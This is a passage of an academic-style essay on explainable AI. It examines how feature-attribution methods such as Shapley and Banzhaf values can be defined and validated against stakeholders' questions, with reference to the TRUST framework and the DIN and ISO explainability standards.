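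Sarpong and Commey describe the checklist as a proposal, and the field has not adopted it as a standard. An eleventh item could fill the gap with little extra work. For the claim about age, one might write that replacing a patient's age with the average age changes the model's risk score by 0.24 on average, and that this doesn't show whether older patients died more often.

### Defining the problem first

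The six-step process that Haufe and colleagues propose could go as follows for the intensive-care model:

1. **Find out what people need to know.** Developers can use interviews, questionnaires and panels from several disciplines. Suppose the doctors want to know whether 80-year-olds are more likely to die than 50-year-olds with the same number of conditions.
2. **Define the problem formally.** If $Y = 1$ means that the patient dies, $A$ is age and $C$ is the number of conditions, the doctors want $P(Y{=}1 \mid A{=}80, C{=}c) - P(Y{=}1 \mid A{=}50, C{=}c)$.
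3. **Design a method.** The simplest one compares death rates in the records.
4. **Analyse the method theoretically.** Here, the analysis would show that the method needs enough patients of both ages for each number of conditions.
5. **Test it on data with known answers.** Developers could simulate records in which age makes a known difference, and others in which it makes none.
6. **Improve secondary qualities.** These include robustness, fairness, well-calibrated uncertainty and agreement with human knowledge.

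In this example, the process produces a difference in death rates and no importance score at all. The doctors may never have needed one.

Haufe and colleagues present these steps as preliminary and expect the research community to refine them. They cite partial examples, such as the formal definition of recourse by Karimi and colleagues. That definition requires a complete causal model, which led to the development of algorithms that work with partial knowledge. The Pattern methods are an example of design and theoretical analysis, and the benchmarks with artificial images are an example of testing.

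No benchmark covers everything that happens in real data, so benchmarks can validate a method only partially, though a counterexample can refute it. Haufe and colleagues also leave open whether a method can have all the secondary qualities at once.

### Whether a definition fits the question

Nobody can formally prove that the definition in the second step is the right one. The doctors might have meant patients with equally severe conditions rather than the same number of conditions. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The two arguments that Bordt and colleagues describe, convergence and derivation, can help with it.

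In the 1930s, mathematicians defined computability in three ways, using Turing machines, the lambda calculus and general recursive functions. These definitions converged, in that all three turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Bordt and colleagues say that attribution methods show "divergence" instead.

There is some convergence in simple cases. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider methods that are linear in the model, are complete for a baseline $x'$ and give zero to features the model ignores. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, all such methods give the same scores:

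$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - x'_j)$$

For smooth, nearly linear models, they also show the scores stay close to this form if small changes in the model can't change the scores much. But this agreement is weak evidence about what people mean by importance, because it follows from requirements that the methods share. In the two-feature classifier with a suppressor variable, this formula gives a score of −0.36 to a feature unrelated to the target.

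Bordt and colleagues' example of a derivation is Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from requirements on degrees of belief. Shapley's four axioms look like a similar argument, but whether they succeed depends on the question.

Suppose someone wants to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. The scores must then add up to that difference, which is the completeness axiom. It also seems reasonable to give equal credit to interchangeable features and none to a feature that never has any effect. The fourth axiom, additivity, is harder to justify intuitively, though it conveniently gives the average of two models the average of their scores. Together, the axioms make a decent case for the Shapley value here, once someone has justified the value function.

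The case is weaker if someone asks how often learning a feature would change the expected output. Suppose that output rises by 1 when all three features are known and otherwise stays the same. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. The Banzhaf value, which Sarpong and Commey mention as an alternative, gives equal weight to every group of other features. Each feature has four such groups and changes the expected output only when it joins the other two features, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. The three scores add up to 3/4, which violates completeness, but 1/4 is the correct answer if every group is equally likely.

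The axioms are also unsuitable for a developer who wants to remove one of two identical features, because completeness and symmetry give each a score of 1/2 even though either one could be removed. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer and co-workers showing that the axioms don't guarantee a good choice of features. Shapley's theorem holds in all these cases, but its axioms are not always reasonable requirements for an answer.

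Taimeskhanov and Garreau try to avoid axioms such as completeness by starting with models so simple that the right scores seem obvious. In their example, two features lie between 0 and 1, and the model outputs 1 if $x_1$ is between $a$ and $b$ and $x_2$ is between $c$ and $d$, and 0 otherwise. They give $x_1$ a score of $d - c$ if it is inside its interval and 0 if it isn't. They reason that when the interval for $x_2$ is wide, $x_2$ nearly always meets its condition, so $x_1$ matters more. Adding up many such models approximates any continuous model, and adding up their scores gives the scores for that model.

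They call this starting point natural, but if both intervals run from 0 to 1, the model always outputs 1 and both features, oddly, score 1 even though the model ignores them. Other starting points lead to other known attribution methods, so intuitions about the simplest models don't determine which method to use either.

### People who don't know what to ask

The six steps depend on people being able to say what they need to know. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) argues that different communities mean different things when they ask an AI system "Why?", and uses the distinction between knowns and unknowns to separate their concerns. Interviews can miss the unknowns. A radiologist can ask whether a model relies on a patient's age, but probably won't ask about chest tubes unless someone already suspects them.

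People may also express their needs too broadly. A doctor might want to know whether to trust a model, but Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic can formalize a concept as broad as trust. They recommend designing explanations to answer specific questions.

Haufe and colleagues suggest that mixed teams of experts work out the needs and the formal definitions together. This seems sensible, because a draft definition gives people something concrete to object to. For example, if developers told a geneticist that a method with the statistical association property gives a score of zero to genes that matter only in combination, she might realise that those were the genes she was looking for. The team could then reject the definition, even though it could never have proved it correct.

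### Usefulness as the standard

Some philosophers would object that formal correctness is the wrong goal. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts two theories of explanation. On a non-pragmatic theory, an explanation is the correct answer to a question, whether or not the listener understands it. On a pragmatic theory, it is a good answer for a particular audience, so a correct answer may not qualify. The paper favours the pragmatic theory for AI but notes that this theory needs a standard that isn't too subjective.

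Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanations should aim at understanding. He would relax the condition that an explanation must be true, because many machine-learning models make it impossible to meet. He defends using simpler models that approximate the original.

This is a good objection to formulas that nobody can use. Hardly anyone in the survey by Kaur and colleagues could say what the score on a plot meant. But a sense of understanding is a poor substitute for accuracy. Haufe and colleagues cite research on how cognitive biases can make people feel that they understand an incorrect explanation. An approximation is less risky if it comes with a statement of how far its outputs differ from the model's, and for which inputs.

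In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) combine the two standards. They call an interpretation relevant if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". A patient, a doctor and a statistician may want different interpretations of the same model, but these should be consistent with each other. The model must also predict well, and the interpretation must accurately describe what the model has learned. An engineer who only wants better predictions may accept a less accurate description than an auditor checking for unfairness would.

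Bordt and colleagues agree that explanations should address questions people have. But they expect most importance scores to be useful mainly to experts, much as interpreting p-values requires statistical training. On this view, a hospital might need someone to explain the scores to its doctors.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) extends the 2019 framework, which Yu co-wrote, into five tiers of evidence called TRUST. The first requires predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance to a specific task and audience. The second adds review by independent experts. The third requires stable results, stated in terms that everyone involved understands the same way, since "bias" can mean systematic error to a statistician and discrimination to a regulator. The fourth requires tests on dozens of varied tasks, and the fifth requires new experiments or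 field trials that confirm what the method suggested. A standard form, the TRUST card, records the results.

Their main example is iterative random forests, which finds features that repeatedly occur together in decision trees. In a study of a heart disease, biologists reviewed the gene interactions it found without knowing how the method had ranked them. The list also contained middle-ranked and random interactions as controls. This is a much better test than asking experts whether a result looks plausible. However, the tiers came from work on this method, so its good results are weak evidence for the framework. A successful experiment also supports a particular biological hypothesis but doesn't establish what a score of zero means.

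### Technical standards

*DIN SPEC 92001-3* (Olschewski, Bluhm and colleagues, 2023) is a guide to explainability written for the German Institute for Standardization by 24 authors, including Haufe. Its table of contents (DIN, 2023) lists stakeholders' information needs, requirement analysis, and the documentation, fidelity and validation of explanations. These topics overlap considerably with the six steps, and Haufe and colleagues cite the guide to support starting from requirements.

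They also criticise it, along with several other frameworks, as too abstract to provide concrete rules for particular uses. DIN describes the guide as "not a requirements specification" and as a basis for formulating specific requirements. A hospital that wants its suppliers to state the baseline of every score would have to write that requirement itself.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification on explainability published in September 2025, describes methods and gives guidance on which ones suit different stakeholders' objectives. A draft circulated in March 2025 defines a feature-based explanation as one based on input features, and gives the example of measuring how much each feature contributes to an output. The definition doesn't specify what "contributes" means or require a baseline, so a bare list of SHAP values would satisfy it. The draft also uses "interpretation"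 for a person's understanding of the reasons for a decision, whereas Bordt and colleagues use it for a clear relationship between a statistic and an intuitive concept.
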